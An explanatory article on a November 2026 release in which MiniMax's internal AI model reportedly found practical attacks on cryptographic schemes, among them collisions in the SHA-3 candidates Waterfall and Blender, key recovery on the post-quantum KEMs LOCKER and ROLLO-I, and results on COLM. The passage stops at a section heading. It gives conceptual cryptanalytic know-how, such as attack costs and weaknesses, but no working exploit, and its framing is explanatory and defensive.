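# The cryptographic schemes attacked in MiniMax's November 2026 cryptanalysis release

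## What MiniMax published and how to read a cryptographic break

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat the ciphers, hash functions, signature methods and other cryptographic schemes that keep data secret or reveal tampering. The workings of a modern scheme are public and only its keys are secret, so a cryptanalyst starts from the full description and looks for an attack that takes less work than the designers thought possible. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax published a batch of such attacks, most of which came from an AI model that the company has not released. The targets were research designs, old competition entries and public challenge problems, and several of the attacks finish within seconds on an ordinary processor.

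### The release

MiniMax published a research post on 20 November 2026. Technical papers and supporting code appeared in a public repository the same day, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). The company announced the release more widely through its official public account on the evening of Sunday 22 November, according to *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026) in the business daily Yicai (第一财经). Much of the press coverage therefore uses the later date.

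The post calls the model MiniMax's Internal Model, or MIM, and describes it as a research model for internal use only. Outside the company, only vetted researchers can get access, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). TechNode reports that, according to the company, the findings came primarily from the model, and the research team organised and verified them. Who did the work matters a good deal for judging what AI can do but very little for assessing the schemes, because two messages with the same hash value are a collision whoever found them, and anyone can check the pair.

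Faisal (2026), in *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles*, counts eight analysis reports, with code that readers can run. The reports and code also document the model's reasoning during the experiments, according to 网易智能's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026), a NetEase news item, which adds that MiniMax invited cryptographers and security researchers to test the results. Eight reports cannot mean one per scheme, since the release touches at least nineteen schemes and challenges. Sorted by kind of result, they are:

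- Attacks on complete designs: the hash functions Waterfall and Blender, the key-agreement schemes LOCKER and ROLLO-I, the authenticated encryption scheme COLM, and the signature scheme SBC-VOLE.
- An attack on a shortened cipher: ARADI, which the US National Security Agency published in 2024.
- Solved challenge instances, meaning published problems of known size that anyone may try: the McEliece challenge of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, and a key-recovery problem for the signature scheme HAWK, which Anthropic had solved earlier and more slowly.
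- Errors in reference code, the program that designers submit to show how their scheme works: DRS, RQC, LAC, KCL, LEDAkem, ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1 and ForkAE.

### What each kind of scheme is for

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash value. People use hash values to check that a file arrived intact, and signature software signs a document's hash value instead of the whole document. Since there are more possible messages than hash values, some different messages must share a value. Designers claim that nobody can find such a pair, called a collision. An attacker who can find collisions at will may be able to prepare two contracts with the same hash value, get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other.

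Authenticated encryption hides messages between two parties who share a secret key. It also lets the receiver detect any change, because every genuine ciphertext carries a tag that only a holder of the key should be able to produce. An attacker can break the scheme by reading a message or by forging one. A forgery can be disastrous even if every past message stays secret, for example if the forged message is a payment order.

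Many such schemes contain a block cipher, which scrambles a small, fixed-size block of data under a secret key by repeating the same few operations many times. Each repetition is called a round.

Digital signatures let strangers verify each other's messages. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody should be able to make one from the public key alone. An attacker who forges even one signature has broken the scheme. Key recovery is worse because the attacker can then sign any message. The recovered key can differ from the original, as long as it works equally well.

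Authenticated encryption requires two parties to share a secret key, and a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, lets them establish one. One party publishes a public key, the other uses it to encrypt and send a random value, and both end up with the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees every message should not be able to learn that secret. An attack on a KEM may expose the shared secret of one session or the secret key used for all of them. LOCKER and ROLLO-I are post-quantum schemes, which means they were designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

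Cryptographers define these promises as games. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for AI models, describes the usual form, in which a challenger holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules permit, and the attacker wins by producing a collision, a forgery or a key. In one common game for KEMs, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one under attack. A scheme is always broken relative to a set of rules, and whether a user has reason to worry can depend on those rules. The same paper describes a recent attack on the core of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. One version recovers the secret in twenty-three minutes, but the attack works only against someone who has misused the scheme by using the same secret with about 109 different public starting values.

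### How much work is too much

Designers state security levels in bits. A claim of 128-bit security means that the fastest attack should take about 2^128 steps (about 3.4 × 10^38), as many as trying every possible 128-bit key. The largest supercomputers do roughly 10^18 simple arithmetic operations a second, and testing one key takes many operations. Even a machine that could test 10^18 keys a second would need about 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or some eleven trillion years, to try them all. The universe is about fourteen billion years old. A thousand such machines would reduce the work for each by about ten bits, but would still need eleven billion years.

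A hash function's security against collisions, measured in bits, is at most half the length of its hash value. Someone looking for a collision can compare each new value with all the earlier ones, so they are likely to find a match much sooner than they would find one particular value. A hash function with 256-bit values therefore offers at most 128 bits of security against collisions.

At the other end of the scale, an attack that finishes in a few seconds on one processor core takes roughly 2^33 elementary operations. Many of MiniMax's results are in this range. A running time in seconds is such strong evidence against a complete design because no plausible error in counting operations could explain the gap between 2^33 and 2^128.

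Besides taking time, an attack may need more memory than exists or more data than any victim will ever produce. The best known attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the standard block cipher, takes about 2^99 steps, and Fluri and colleagues list it with 2^98 units of memory and 2^97 of data. Nobody could collect that much encrypted material, even with unlimited computing power.

In *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*, the technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网) asked a cryptographer who had worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics what a sound result has to include. According to the cryptographer, the analyst must first specify the rules, such as how much data the attacker sees and how many queries are allowed. The idea must then become an algorithm that runs and produces something checkable, such as a key, a valid forgery or a collision. The analyst must also state how much time, memory,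 data and computing power the attack takes. The attack should work again in an ordinary environment and survive third-party review.

### Practical or theoretical, full or shortened, design or code

A practical attack is one that somebody has run to completion on real hardware. A theoretical attack beats the security claim on paper but needs too much computation to run. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 steps against a scheme that claims 128 bits. That is about 275 billion times fewer steps than claimed, but the machine imagined above would still need almost forty years to finish. The security claim is still false, and cryptographers treat it that way, partly because later analysts tend to improve on a first attack. But no user of the scheme has lost anything yet. MiniMax's release is interesting largely because the company reports turning several theoretical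 attacks into practical ones.

Analysts who cannot break a full cipher usually attack a version with fewer rounds. The results need careful reading, because the work required does not rise evenly with each added round. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on AES take roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The five-round attack finishes almost immediately, the six-round attack takes a serious but feasible computation, and nobody can carry out the seven-round attack. A reduced-round attack shows how much margin the designers left, but it is a poor guide to whether or when the full cipher will be broken, because some techniques that work on a short version stop working on a longer one.

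An attack can reach most of a cipher's rounds and still leave a thin security margin. PRESENT, an international standard for small devices, has 31 rounds and an 80-bit key in its common version. The best attack in the same paper's list reaches 29 of those rounds. It takes about 2^79 steps, roughly half the work of trying every key, and needs data for about 95 per cent of all possible blocks.

Similar caution applies to challenge instances. They are published in graded sizes, many well below what anyone would deploy, so that researchers can test their estimates of how the work of an attack grows with size. Solving one shows that an attack is feasible at that size. For the parameters that designers choose to reach a stated security level in real use, the result is evidence about how hard an attack would be, but it does not break the scheme.

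Whether a flaw is in the design or the code is separate from how hard it is to exploit. An attack on reference code can take under a second and forge signatures for every parameter set, yet the scheme may still be sound, because a program that followed the specification would resist the attack. The remedy is to correct the code, though products that copied the faulty version are vulnerable until they are fixed too. If the flaw is in the design, every correct program has the weakness, and the designers must change the scheme or abandon it. Errors in code are also found more often. When Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models on schemes with no known practical attack, the models broke fourteen at full strength, ten of them through errors in the reference code.

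In intermediate cases, the specification omits something that matters, so a programmer can follow it faithfully and still produce something insecure. The benchmark puts two of the fourteen, LIMA and DAGS, in this class and counts them as findings about the scheme. That seems right, because a user cannot be expected to supply a safeguard that the designers left out. Only the remaining two, SpoC and KINDI, had a plain flaw in the design.

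### Candidates and standards

Most of the schemes in MiniMax's release were entered in competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but never became standards. NIST publishes a call, teams from universities and companies submit designs, and cryptographers around the world spend several years attacking them while NIST narrows the field. The competition for the hash standard SHA-3 followed this usual course. NIST opened it in November 2007, received 64 submissions by October 2008 and accepted 51 of them as first-round candidates that December. It cut the field to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010, then chose Keccak in October 2012 after further public review.

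Fluri and colleagues drew their test problems from four of these competitions and counted the entries that NIST passed over at each stage:

| Competition | Years | Out in round one | Out in round two | Out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block ciphers) | 1997–2000 | 10 | 4 | – |
| SHA-3 (hash functions) | 2007–2012 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Lightweight cryptography (authenticated encryption for small devices) | 2019–2023 | 24 | 22 | 9 |
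| Post-quantum cryptography (KEMs, public-key encryption and signatures) | from 2016 | 37 | 15 | 11 |

An entry can drop out of a competition because someone broke it, because it was slow, or because a rival did the same job better. Few people study it afterwards. Fluri and colleagues note that many entries eliminated early have no known break but have had little attention, so practical attacks on them may exist that nobody has looked for. A scheme described as "unbroken since 2008" may have withstood hundreds of experts, or only a handful who examined it for a few months. Reaching a late round doesn't guarantee security either. SIKE, a post-quantum KEM, reached the fourth round before an attack ended its candidacy.

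Some targets come from outside NIST's competitions. SBC-VOLE is from a paper at ASIACRYPT 2025, a leading cryptography conference, and ARADI came directly from the agency that designed it. Conference peer review checks whether a paper's argument is sound, but it involves far fewer people and takes far less time than a NIST competition.

MiniMax has said that its findings do not affect today's mainstream standards, and it names AES, RSA and SHA-256 as examples in a note that the news site ITHome carried in IT之家's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* (2026). AES encrypts most of the world's stored and transmitted data, RSA is a long-established public-key method for encryption and signatures, and SHA-256 is the hash function behind many digital signatures. None of the three is among the release's targets, nor is any post-quantum algorithm that NIST has adopted. TechNode writes, more narrowly,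 that the work does not establish attacks on such standards. That wording is safer because the release does not measure how well AES would resist a model's attack. The results closest to real use are those on the McEliece and HAWK challenges. The problem behind McEliece also underlies a candidate in NIST's post-quantum process, and HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review before Anthropic's attack in July 2026.

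## Collisions in two SHA-3 candidates, Waterfall and Blender

Bob Hattersley designed Waterfall and Colin Bradbury designed Blender for NIST's SHA-3 competition in 2008. NIST accepted both among its 51 first-round candidates that December. Hattersley conceded during the first round that Waterfall was broken and withdrew it, and NIST dropped Blender in July 2009, when it cut the field to 14. By then other cryptographers had published theoretical attacks on each, but the competition-era records contain no pair of messages that collides under either full design. MIM finds such pairs for both in a few seconds at most.

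### The generic cost of a collision

An attacker who knows no weakness in a hash function can still find a collision by hashing many messages until two of the values match. Among q messages there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs. In a sound function with n-bit values, each pair matches with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of matches is about q²/2^(n+1). For a 256-bit hash, 2^128 messages give an expected half a match and a 39 per cent chance of at least one. An even chance requires about 1.18 × 2^128 messages. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, the attack takes around 2^(n/2) hashes rather than 2^n.

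Like all SHA-3 entries, Waterfall and Blender had to offer hash values of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits. Finding a collision had to take about as many steps as a generic attack, or roughly 2^112, 2^128, 2^192 and 2^256 respectively.

Entries also had to resist preimage and second-preimage attacks. In a preimage attack, the attacker is given a hash value and must find a message that produces it. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker is given a message and must find a different one with the same hash value. Against a sound 256-bit hash, either attack should take about 2^256 steps, at least for short messages. A collision is easier to find because the attacker chooses both messages, so a function can resist second-preimage attacks and still be vulnerable to collisions.

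### Waterfall: one theoretical attack, then withdrawal

*Waterfall Hash* (Hattersley, 2008) describes a hash function that keeps about 2,990 bits of internal state while it reads a message and condenses that state into a hash value only at the end. Hattersley expected a conventional candidate to keep 512 bits. He argued that the large state and a carefully chosen way of updating it gave security "with a large margin of confidence" against every attack he had considered.

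Most of that argument concerned second preimages. The specification, dated 15 October 2008, has six or seven pages on them and about one on collisions. Hattersley wrote that the other security properties either derived from second-preimage resistance or were relatively straightforward to establish. This was the weak point of the argument, because collisions are easier to find than second preimages and resistance to them has to be argued separately.

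Nine weeks later, Fluhrer (2008), in *Collision Attack on the Waterfall Hash Function*, described a method that would find collisions with about 2^70 work at every output size, so a longer hash value would give no extra protection against it. That is 2^58 times less work than a generic attack needs for a 256-bit value, and 2^186 times less for a 512-bit value. Fluhrer wrote that the method "appears" to work and, "if correct", would show that Waterfall lacked the required collision resistance.

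Cryptographers recorded attacks on SHA-3 candidates on the ECRYPT Hash Function Website, a public wiki run from Graz. Its *Waterfall* page lists only Fluhrer's attack. This agrees with MiniMax's description of the earlier work on Waterfall-256 as purely theoretical, with no colliding pair constructed. Analysts did publish colliding pairs for some other candidates at the time. For example, *Collision Attack on Boole* included an actual collision for one version of Boole, another first-round candidate.

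Nobody had run Fluhrer's attack, but it was more feasible than some coverage suggests. 雷峰网 (Leiphone) reports that a supercomputer would have needed ten thousand years or more. But if each of the 2^70 steps takes as much computing as hashing a short message from scratch, which took about 4,400 processor cycles in Hattersley's tests, a machine that does 10^18 operations a second would finish in about two months, given enough memory. That is a lot of computing for a design that its own author had withdrawn as broken, and the eighteen years without a colliding pair are probably due more to lack of interest than to Waterfall's strength.

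AI models had made some progress on Waterfall before MIM. In July 2026, Fluri and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the five models they tested, had broken even the hardest of three weakened versions. But none of the five broke the full design in the main test.

MIM's attack works on the full design. According to MiniMax, it finds collisions across all output lengths in 0.045 seconds on a single core. 雷峰网 reports 3.5 milliseconds for the fastest collision and just under 0.05 seconds for a reliable version.

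A core running at three billion cycles a second completes about 135 million cycles in 0.045 seconds, enough to hash some 30,000 short messages at Hattersley's speed. Those messages form about 450 million pairs. If Waterfall-256 were sound, the chance of a match among them would be about 4 in 10^69. Hattersley had already conceded that the design was broken, and the result demonstrates that Waterfall lacks the collision resistance the competition required, whether or not Fluhrer's method works exactly as described.

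### Blender: a design already broken on paper

Blender attracted more attention. The ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *Blender* lists six results from five papers, all dated 2008 or 2009. For a 256-bit hash value, they come to:

| Attack | Analyst | Cost | Cost against a sound design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | Newbold, 2008 | about 2^152 | 2^256 |
| Preimage | Mendel, 2008 | about 2^136 | 2^256 |
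| Near-collision | Klima, 2008 | example published | below 2^128, depending on how near |
| Semi-free-start collision | Xu and Li, 2008 | example published | 2^128 |
| Preimage | Klima, 2009 | about 2^67 | 2^256 |
| Collision | Klima, 2009 | about 2^67 | 2^128 |

Neither of the two published examples is a real collision. In a near-collision, the two hash values differ in a few bits. In a semi-free-start collision, they are identical, but the attacker has chosen the starting internal values, which a real hash function fixes in its specification. Xu and Li (2008), in *Semi-free start collision attack on Blender*, found their pair with trivial effort by setting those values to zero. The result was a bad sign for the design, but the same two messages would not be expected to collide under Blender as specified.

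The attacks in the last two rows of the table are more serious. In *Huge Multicollisions and Multipreimages of Hash Functions BLENDER-n*, Klima (2009) attacked the complete Blender hash function at all four output sizes in about 10 × 2^(n/4) steps. The attack yields an enormous set of messages that share a value, rather than a single colliding pair. At 256 bits it takes about 1.8 × 10^18 times fewer steps than the generic search. At 224 bits it takes roughly 2^59 steps, which a large computing cluster might manage if it had the memory the attack needs.

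By the usual standard, Blender's full-round collision resistance was broken on paper in January 2009, a few months after the design was submitted. MiniMax is therefore wrong to write that it "had remained unbroken since submission", a claim Faisal repeats in a news report. MiniMax's description of Waterfall, that earlier attacks were theoretical and MIM's is practical, also fits Blender, because the competition-era record contains no colliding pair for the full function.

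MIM finds full-round collisions in Blender-256 in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core. The slower time is about seven billion processor cycles. Klima's attack would need at least 27 billion times as many, even if each of its steps took only one cycle.

### Why the earlier code bugs did not count against the design

Models had "broken" Blender before MIM did, but only through errors in the reference code. Fluri and colleagues list it as one of the ten such schemes, and MiniMax identifies the errors as 64-bit word-size bugs in the C program.

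A word is the unit of data a hash function operates on, and its width is part of the design. Adding two numbers in 32-bit words discards any carry past the thirty-second bit, which a 64-bit word would keep. A program that uses the wrong width therefore computes a different function, which may be much weaker than the one in the specification. This mistake is easy to make in C because some of its number types vary in width from one system to another.

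A collision caused by a programming error shows only that the program is faulty. Anyone can check for this by hashing the same two messages with a corrected program. If the two hashes differ, the error caused the collision, and it doesn't weaken Bradbury's design.

MIM found the same bugs, but according to MiniMax it also broke the underlying construction. Two messages that collide under the specification collide in every program that follows it, so correcting the code does not prevent the collision.

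### Consequences for the two designs, and for SHA-3 and SHA-256

NIST standardised neither function, so any software that relies on one does so because its developer chose it. Maintainers of such software should replace the function, most urgently where people sign documents that someone else prepared.

Old hash values are in less danger. If an archivist hashed a trusted file with Waterfall in 2009 and kept the value, an attacker would need a second preimage to replace the file unnoticed, and MiniMax's post reports only collisions. The attack therefore does not refute Hattersley's main claim, which is about second preimages. Blender would offer the archivist less assurance, because Klima's theoretical attack also covers preimages.

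The collisions change little in practice for the designers, because both entries were out of the competition by July 2009. Hattersley hoped that the ideas in Waterfall might inspire later hash functions even if NIST rejected it, and he described a family of designs that could use different substitution functions, the component that scrambles each word. A collision in the published version does not prove that every member of the family is weak. But anyone who revives the approach now needs a convincing argument that collisions are hard to find, which does not follow from the difficulty of finding second preimages.

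The attacks on Waterfall and Blender are not evidence of weakness in SHA-3 or SHA-256. A generic search works against any hash function, but an attack that beats it exploits how a particular function mixes its data. SHA-3 is Keccak, a separate design with its own internal operations. SHA-256 belongs to the Merkle–Damgård family, which processes a message block by block and passes a small state from each block to the next. Hattersley described Waterfall as unrelated to that family. Waterfall borrows a small substitution table from AES, but AES arranges the table quite differently, so a flaw in how Waterfall combines its parts is not evidence against AES.

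Blender's known weaknesses are just as specific to its own design. *Structural Attacks on Two SHA-3 Candidates* (2009) traced its preimage attack to Blender's structure, and the attack works whatever compression function, the core mixing step, Blender uses.

The two collisions also do not indicate how MIM would fare against a hash function with no published shortcut. Before MIM started, analysts had already reduced the work of finding a collision for 256-bit values to about 2^70 for Waterfall and 2^67 for Blender. MIM reduced it to a few seconds or less, which is a large improvement, but both designs had already failed their security claims.

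## Attacks on the post-quantum candidates LOCKER and ROLLO-I

LOCKER and ROLLO-I are post-quantum KEMs from a group of mostly French cryptographers. Like that of Waterfall and Blender, their security was in doubt well before MIM attacked them. In 2019 and 2020 several of ROLLO's own designers helped show that its parameters were too small, and NIST dropped the scheme after the second round of its competition. Those earlier attacks were theoretical, whereas MIM's finish in seconds.

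### Decoding in the rank metric

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can remove transmission errors. The message together with its redundancy is called a codeword. Recovering the original codeword from a damaged one is easy if the code has a suitable structure and, as far as anyone knows, very hard if the code looks random. In 1978 Robert McEliece built an encryption scheme on this difference. The sender adds errors on purpose, and only the holder of the secret key knows the structure that makes them easy to remove. Chee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) write in *Analysis of Layered ROLLO-I* that McEliece's scheme has kept essentially the same security for more than 45 years, but that its public keys are too big for applications that send them often.

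In McEliece's scheme, the size of an error is the number of positions it changes. In the rank metric, a word is a table of bits, and the size of an error is its rank, the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built by addition. An error of rank 5 can change bits all over a table with 94 columns, but each column of the error is a sum of columns from the same set of five, so at most 32 different columns can occur. The rank-metric decoding problem is to find a low-rank error from the damaged word and a description of the code.

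The rank metric appealed to designers because it allowed small keys. A public key has to describe a code, and describing one of ROLLO-I-128's size with no special structure would take about 27.6 million bits, or 3.4 megabytes. Bardet, Briaud and colleagues (2019), in *An Algebraic Attack on Rank Metric Code-Based Cryptosystems*, explain that designers prefer codes that treat each column as a single number in a larger number system. This shortens the description by a factor of 79, the column's length in bits, to about 44 kilobytes. ROLLO-I also has a ring structure, similar to those in lattice-based cryptography, that lets 47 such numbers determine the whole code, so the public key fits in 465 bytes.

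In 2019 Bardet and colleagues thought that the first of these key-shortening structures "may not have a significant impact" on the difficulty of decoding. But in 2020 an overlapping team, Bardet, Bros and colleagues, noted in *Improvements of Algebraic Attacks for solving the Rank Decoding and MinRank problems* that the best algorithms took advantage of it.

### From three entries to one

Gabidulin, Paramonov and Tretjakov introduced rank-metric cryptography in 1991, and Overbeck broke their scheme about ten years later by exploiting the structure of its codes. LOCKER, LAKE and Ouroboros-R, all submitted to NIST on 30 November 2017, are based on low-rank parity-check codes, a newer family with much less structure to hide.

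The three teams merged their entries a year later under the name ROLLO, for Rank-Ouroboros, LAKE and LOCKER. According to the timeline on the ROLLO website, NIST selected the merged scheme for Round 2 on 30 January 2019. LAKE became ROLLO-I, and LOCKER became ROLLO-II. MiniMax's two targets are therefore closely related but distinct schemes, and a result on one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

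### How the original parameters lost their security margin

Until 2019 cryptographers expected the main threat to come from combinatorial attacks, which are refined forms of guessing. Algebraic attacks, which express the problem as a system of equations, seemed ineffective at the sizes used in cryptography. Bardet and colleagues overturned that view in October 2019 with an attack on ROLLO-I-256 that they put at 200 bits, against a claim of 256. The second paper followed in February 2020 and lowered the estimates much further. It gives these figures, in bits, for the Round 2 parameters:

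| Parameter set | Claimed security | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLLO-I-128 | 128 | 117 | 71 |
| ROLLO-I-192 | 192 | 144 | 87 |
| ROLLO-I-256 | 256 | 197 | 151 |

The 2020 estimates for LOCKER's successor, ROLLO-II, are somewhat higher, at 93, 111 and 159 bits for its three sizes, but still well below the claimed security levels.

Bardet and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the "ROLLO parameters are broken and need to be changed". Three of them, Magali Bardet, Philippe Gaborit and Jean-Pierre Tillich, are also listed as ROLLO submitters, so the conclusion comes partly from the scheme's own designers. Two of the others worked at NIST.

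The estimated attack on ROLLO-I-128 was not far from practical. It takes 2^71 single-bit operations, which a machine doing 10^18 of them a second would finish in about forty minutes. The count leaves out storing and moving the data, which would make a real attack slower and more expensive. ROLLO-I-192 would take the same machine about five years.

Chee and colleagues report that a later paper proved one approach in the 2020 analysis too optimistic. They still use the approach behind the figures for ROLLO-I-128 and ROLLO-I-192, so those figures stand. The figure of 151 bits for ROLLO-I-256 is less certain because it came from a different calculation. A more conventional calculation in the same paper gives 158 bits, and both results are below the claimed 256.

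The designers issued larger parameters, and ROLLO's download page has an updated submission package dated 21 April 2020, about two months after the second paper. According to Chee and colleagues, the attacks had not completely broken the rank-metric systems, and the new parameters would have resisted them. They also say the attacks had shown that rank-metric codes "were not mature enough to be used", and that the larger parameters would have made the systems slower. NIST advanced no rank-metric design to Round 3, so RQC was eliminated along with ROLLO. MIM's reported attack on RQC-128 exploits a fault in its code, not the decoding problem.

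### What MIM recovered

MiniMax states that neither LOCKER nor ROLLO-I had a practical key-recovery attack against its full parameters before MIM. This is consistent with the published record, where the 71-bit figure was still only an estimate. However, ROLLO-I's designers had given up these parameters six years earlier, so the lack of a practical attack does not mean the schemes were in good standing.

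MIM first fixed memory-handling bugs in the reference code and then solved the decoding problem itself. The weakness is therefore in the design, whereas earlier models' attacks on Blender relied on flaws in the program.

The two results differ in what the attacker gets:

| | LOCKER | ROLLO-I-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | The shared secret | An equivalent secret key, from the public key alone |
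| Parameters | All sets | The 2019 version |
| Time | 2 seconds | About 6 seconds on one core |
| Memory | 58 megabytes | Under 2 megabytes |

In this kind of scheme, the sender picks a random low-rank error and sends it in disguised form, and both sides derive the shared secret from it. Someone who recovers the error from an intercepted ciphertext learns the secret for that session only and has to repeat the work for the next. But each session takes only 2 seconds, so an eavesdropper could work through about 43,000 recorded connections a day on one machine.

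ROLLO-I's secret key is a pair of low-rank vectors, and the public key is essentially one divided by the other. Multiplying both vectors by the same number leaves the quotient unchanged, so each public key has a great many secret keys that work equally well, and an attacker needs only one. Key recovery is the stronger of the two results because the attacker can then decrypt every past or future session set up with that public key, without repeating the attack. The difference shrinks if users generate a new key pair for each connection, because the attacker must then run the 6-second attack on each.

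In neither case does the attacker need a quantum computer. Nor does the victim have to misuse the scheme or answer any queries.

The drop in memory that news reports repeated, from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, applies to LOCKER and is a factor of about 720 million. According to 雷峰网 (Leiphone), the larger number is what a conventional method would need, so the factor does not compare MIM's attack with one that had already been run. The smaller number matters more for LOCKER's security because any laptop has 58 megabytes to spare. The same article gives attack times of 1.15 seconds on twelve processor threads for the parameter set LOCKER-I and 5.97 seconds on a single core for ROLLO-I-128.

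The new attack on ROLLO-I-128 also takes far less computation than the published estimate. A 3 GHz core completes about 18 billion cycles in 5.97 seconds. Even if it processed 512 bits per cycle, it would perform about 9 × 10^12 single-bit operations, or roughly 2^43. That is about 260 million times fewer than the 2020 paper's estimate of 2^71, which was already 2^57 times below the security claim.

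### Which versions are broken, and which are not

The only version of LOCKER to consider is the package its designers submitted in November 2017. MIM broke all of its parameter sets, so switching to a larger one would not make the original scheme secure.

雷峰网 identifies the ROLLO target as the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128. MiniMax's post gives no year and mentions no other ROLLO parameter set. ROLLO's archive has packages from April and August 2019. Both predate April 2020, when the designers enlarged the parameters, so the attack is on parameters they had already replaced. The post reports no key recovery for ROLLO-I-192 or ROLLO-I-256, though their security claims had been false in theory since 2019.

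The attack does not break the April 2020 parameters, but it weakens the case for them. The designers chose them to withstand the attacks known in early 2020, and the best of those attacks on ROLLO-I-128 took at least 28 bits more work than necessary. The same reduction would leave a parameter set with exactly 128 bits of security at about 100 bits, and the attack would be only theoretical. The reduction could, however, be much smaller or much larger at other sizes. 雷峰网 reports that MIM's method set new records on 14 of 27 configurations, which suggests that its advantage over earlier work is uneven. The stated security levels of the 2020 parameters are out of date until someone recalculates the work needed to attack them.

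### Rank-metric cryptography after ROLLO

An earlier attempt to make ROLLO-I faster weakened its security. Layered ROLLO-I, a submission to South Korea's post-quantum competition, wrapped a smaller ROLLO-I in an extra layer meant to make attackers solve a larger problem. Its designers claimed a 30 to 70 per cent improvement in performance at the same security. Chee and colleagues showed that anyone could remove the layer using public information, leaving about 41, 55 and 72 bits of security instead of the claimed 128, 192 and 256. The designers revised the scheme three times, and the same analysts found efficient attacks on every security level of the first three versions and on two of the three levels of the fourth.

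Part of the difficulty is that a legitimate receiver can decode only if the error's rank is low. For systems of the ROLLO and RQC type, that rank has to grow roughly with the square root of the code's length, and *RQC revisited and more cryptanalysis for Rank-based Cryptography* (2022) observes that algebraic attacks are very efficient for such parameters. The paper also describes newer variants of the decoding problem that allow better parameters.

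Some signature schemes also rely on rank-metric decoding, and they have fared better recently. In *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2*, Sauerbier Couvée and two colleagues (2025) announced an attack on RYDE, which was then in the second round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes. In July 2025 they put the attack's complexity at 104, 153 and 210 bits for the three security levels. Sixteen days later they withdrew the figures because an assumption behind them needed revising, and wrote that RYDE's parameters were still secure. That assessment was based on the attacks known in August 2025. MIM's result on ROLLO-I-128 is a good reason to reassess RYDE's security, although some of the improvement may depend on features that RYDE lacks, such as the ring structure that makes ROLLO-I's keys so short.

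New encryption schemes continue to appear. *Subcodes of Lambda-Gabidulin Codes for Compact-Ciphertext Cryptography* (2026) proposes one and estimates its resistance from how much computation published attacks require, including the kind that Bardet and colleagues introduced in 2020. Designers normally choose parameters this way, but the estimate can be too high if a better attack has yet to be found.

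Theoretical work on the decoding problem cannot fill that gap. *On the NP-Hardness of Rank-Metric Minimum Distance and Syndrome Decoding* (2026) examines whether the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows without limit. A KEM uses random cases of one fixed size, often with extra structure, and these can be easy even when the general problem is hard.

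NIST's main post-quantum KEM, ML-KEM, relies on lattices. McEliece's scheme uses codes but measures errors by how many positions they affect, so an improvement in rank-metric decoding does not carry over to it. Anyone who still runs LOCKER or the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128, most likely in an experiment, should treat all traffic that depended on it as readable by an attacker.

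## Attacks on two peer-reviewed schemes, COLM and SBC-VOLE

COLM and SBC-VOLE had much better reputations than the hash functions and KEMs that MIM broke, which were all in doubt years before the attacks. COLM is one of six authenticated encryption schemes that won an international competition in 2019, and SBC-VOLE is a signature scheme from ASIACRYPT 2025. Their designers gave security proofs for both. According to Faisal, MIM forged authenticated ciphertexts for COLM after only two encryption queries and recovered keys from SBC-VOLE.

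MiniMax refers to results on "several peer-reviewed constructions". Faisal names COLM and SBC-VOLE. The only other recent design that TechNode and 雷峰网 (Leiphone) mention is the block cipher ARADI, and MIM attacked a shortened version of it.

### COLM and the CAESAR competition

CAESAR, the Competition for Authenticated Encryption: Security, Applicability, and Robustness, began in 2013. It worked much like NIST's competitions. Teams submitted 57 designs in 2014, and a committee of cryptographers narrowed the field over several rounds. In February 2019 the committee announced a final portfolio with two schemes for each of three uses:

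| Intended use | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Small devices | Ascon (first choice), ACORN (second choice) |
| High speed | AEGIS-128, OCB |
| Defence in depth | Deoxys-II (first choice), COLM (second choice) |

COLM's designers created it by merging two of their earlier entries, COPA and ELmD. Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues described the finished scheme in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2024. COLM is based on AES and encrypts the data in two layers with a mixing step between them, so it needs about twice as many AES operations as a single-layer scheme.

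The extra work should keep the scheme secure even when the surrounding system uses it incorrectly. The CAESAR committee was most concerned about repeated nonces. A nonce is a number that the sender supplies with each message and should never use twice under the same key. Nonces repeat in practice, for example when a device loses its counter in a power cut or an administrator restores a virtual machine from a backup. With AES-GCM, the most common authenticated encryption scheme on the web, even one repeated nonce can let an attacker forge messages.

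Twelve of CAESAR's third-round candidates guaranteed security only if nonces never repeated. COLM, AEZ and one version of Deoxys did not depend on this condition. In its criteria for defence in depth, the committee listed authenticity despite repeated nonces as critical and limited damage to confidentiality as desirable.

COLM's designers claimed that, with unique nonces, an attacker should learn nothing about a message except its length. If a nonce repeats, the attacker can also see whether two messages begin with the same blocks, because COLM encrypts each block before later ones arrive. The designers claimed authenticity in both cases. These claims apply until a user has encrypted about 2^64 blocks of 16 bytes under one key, or some 295 million terabytes.

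### The claim that the COLM forgery contradicts

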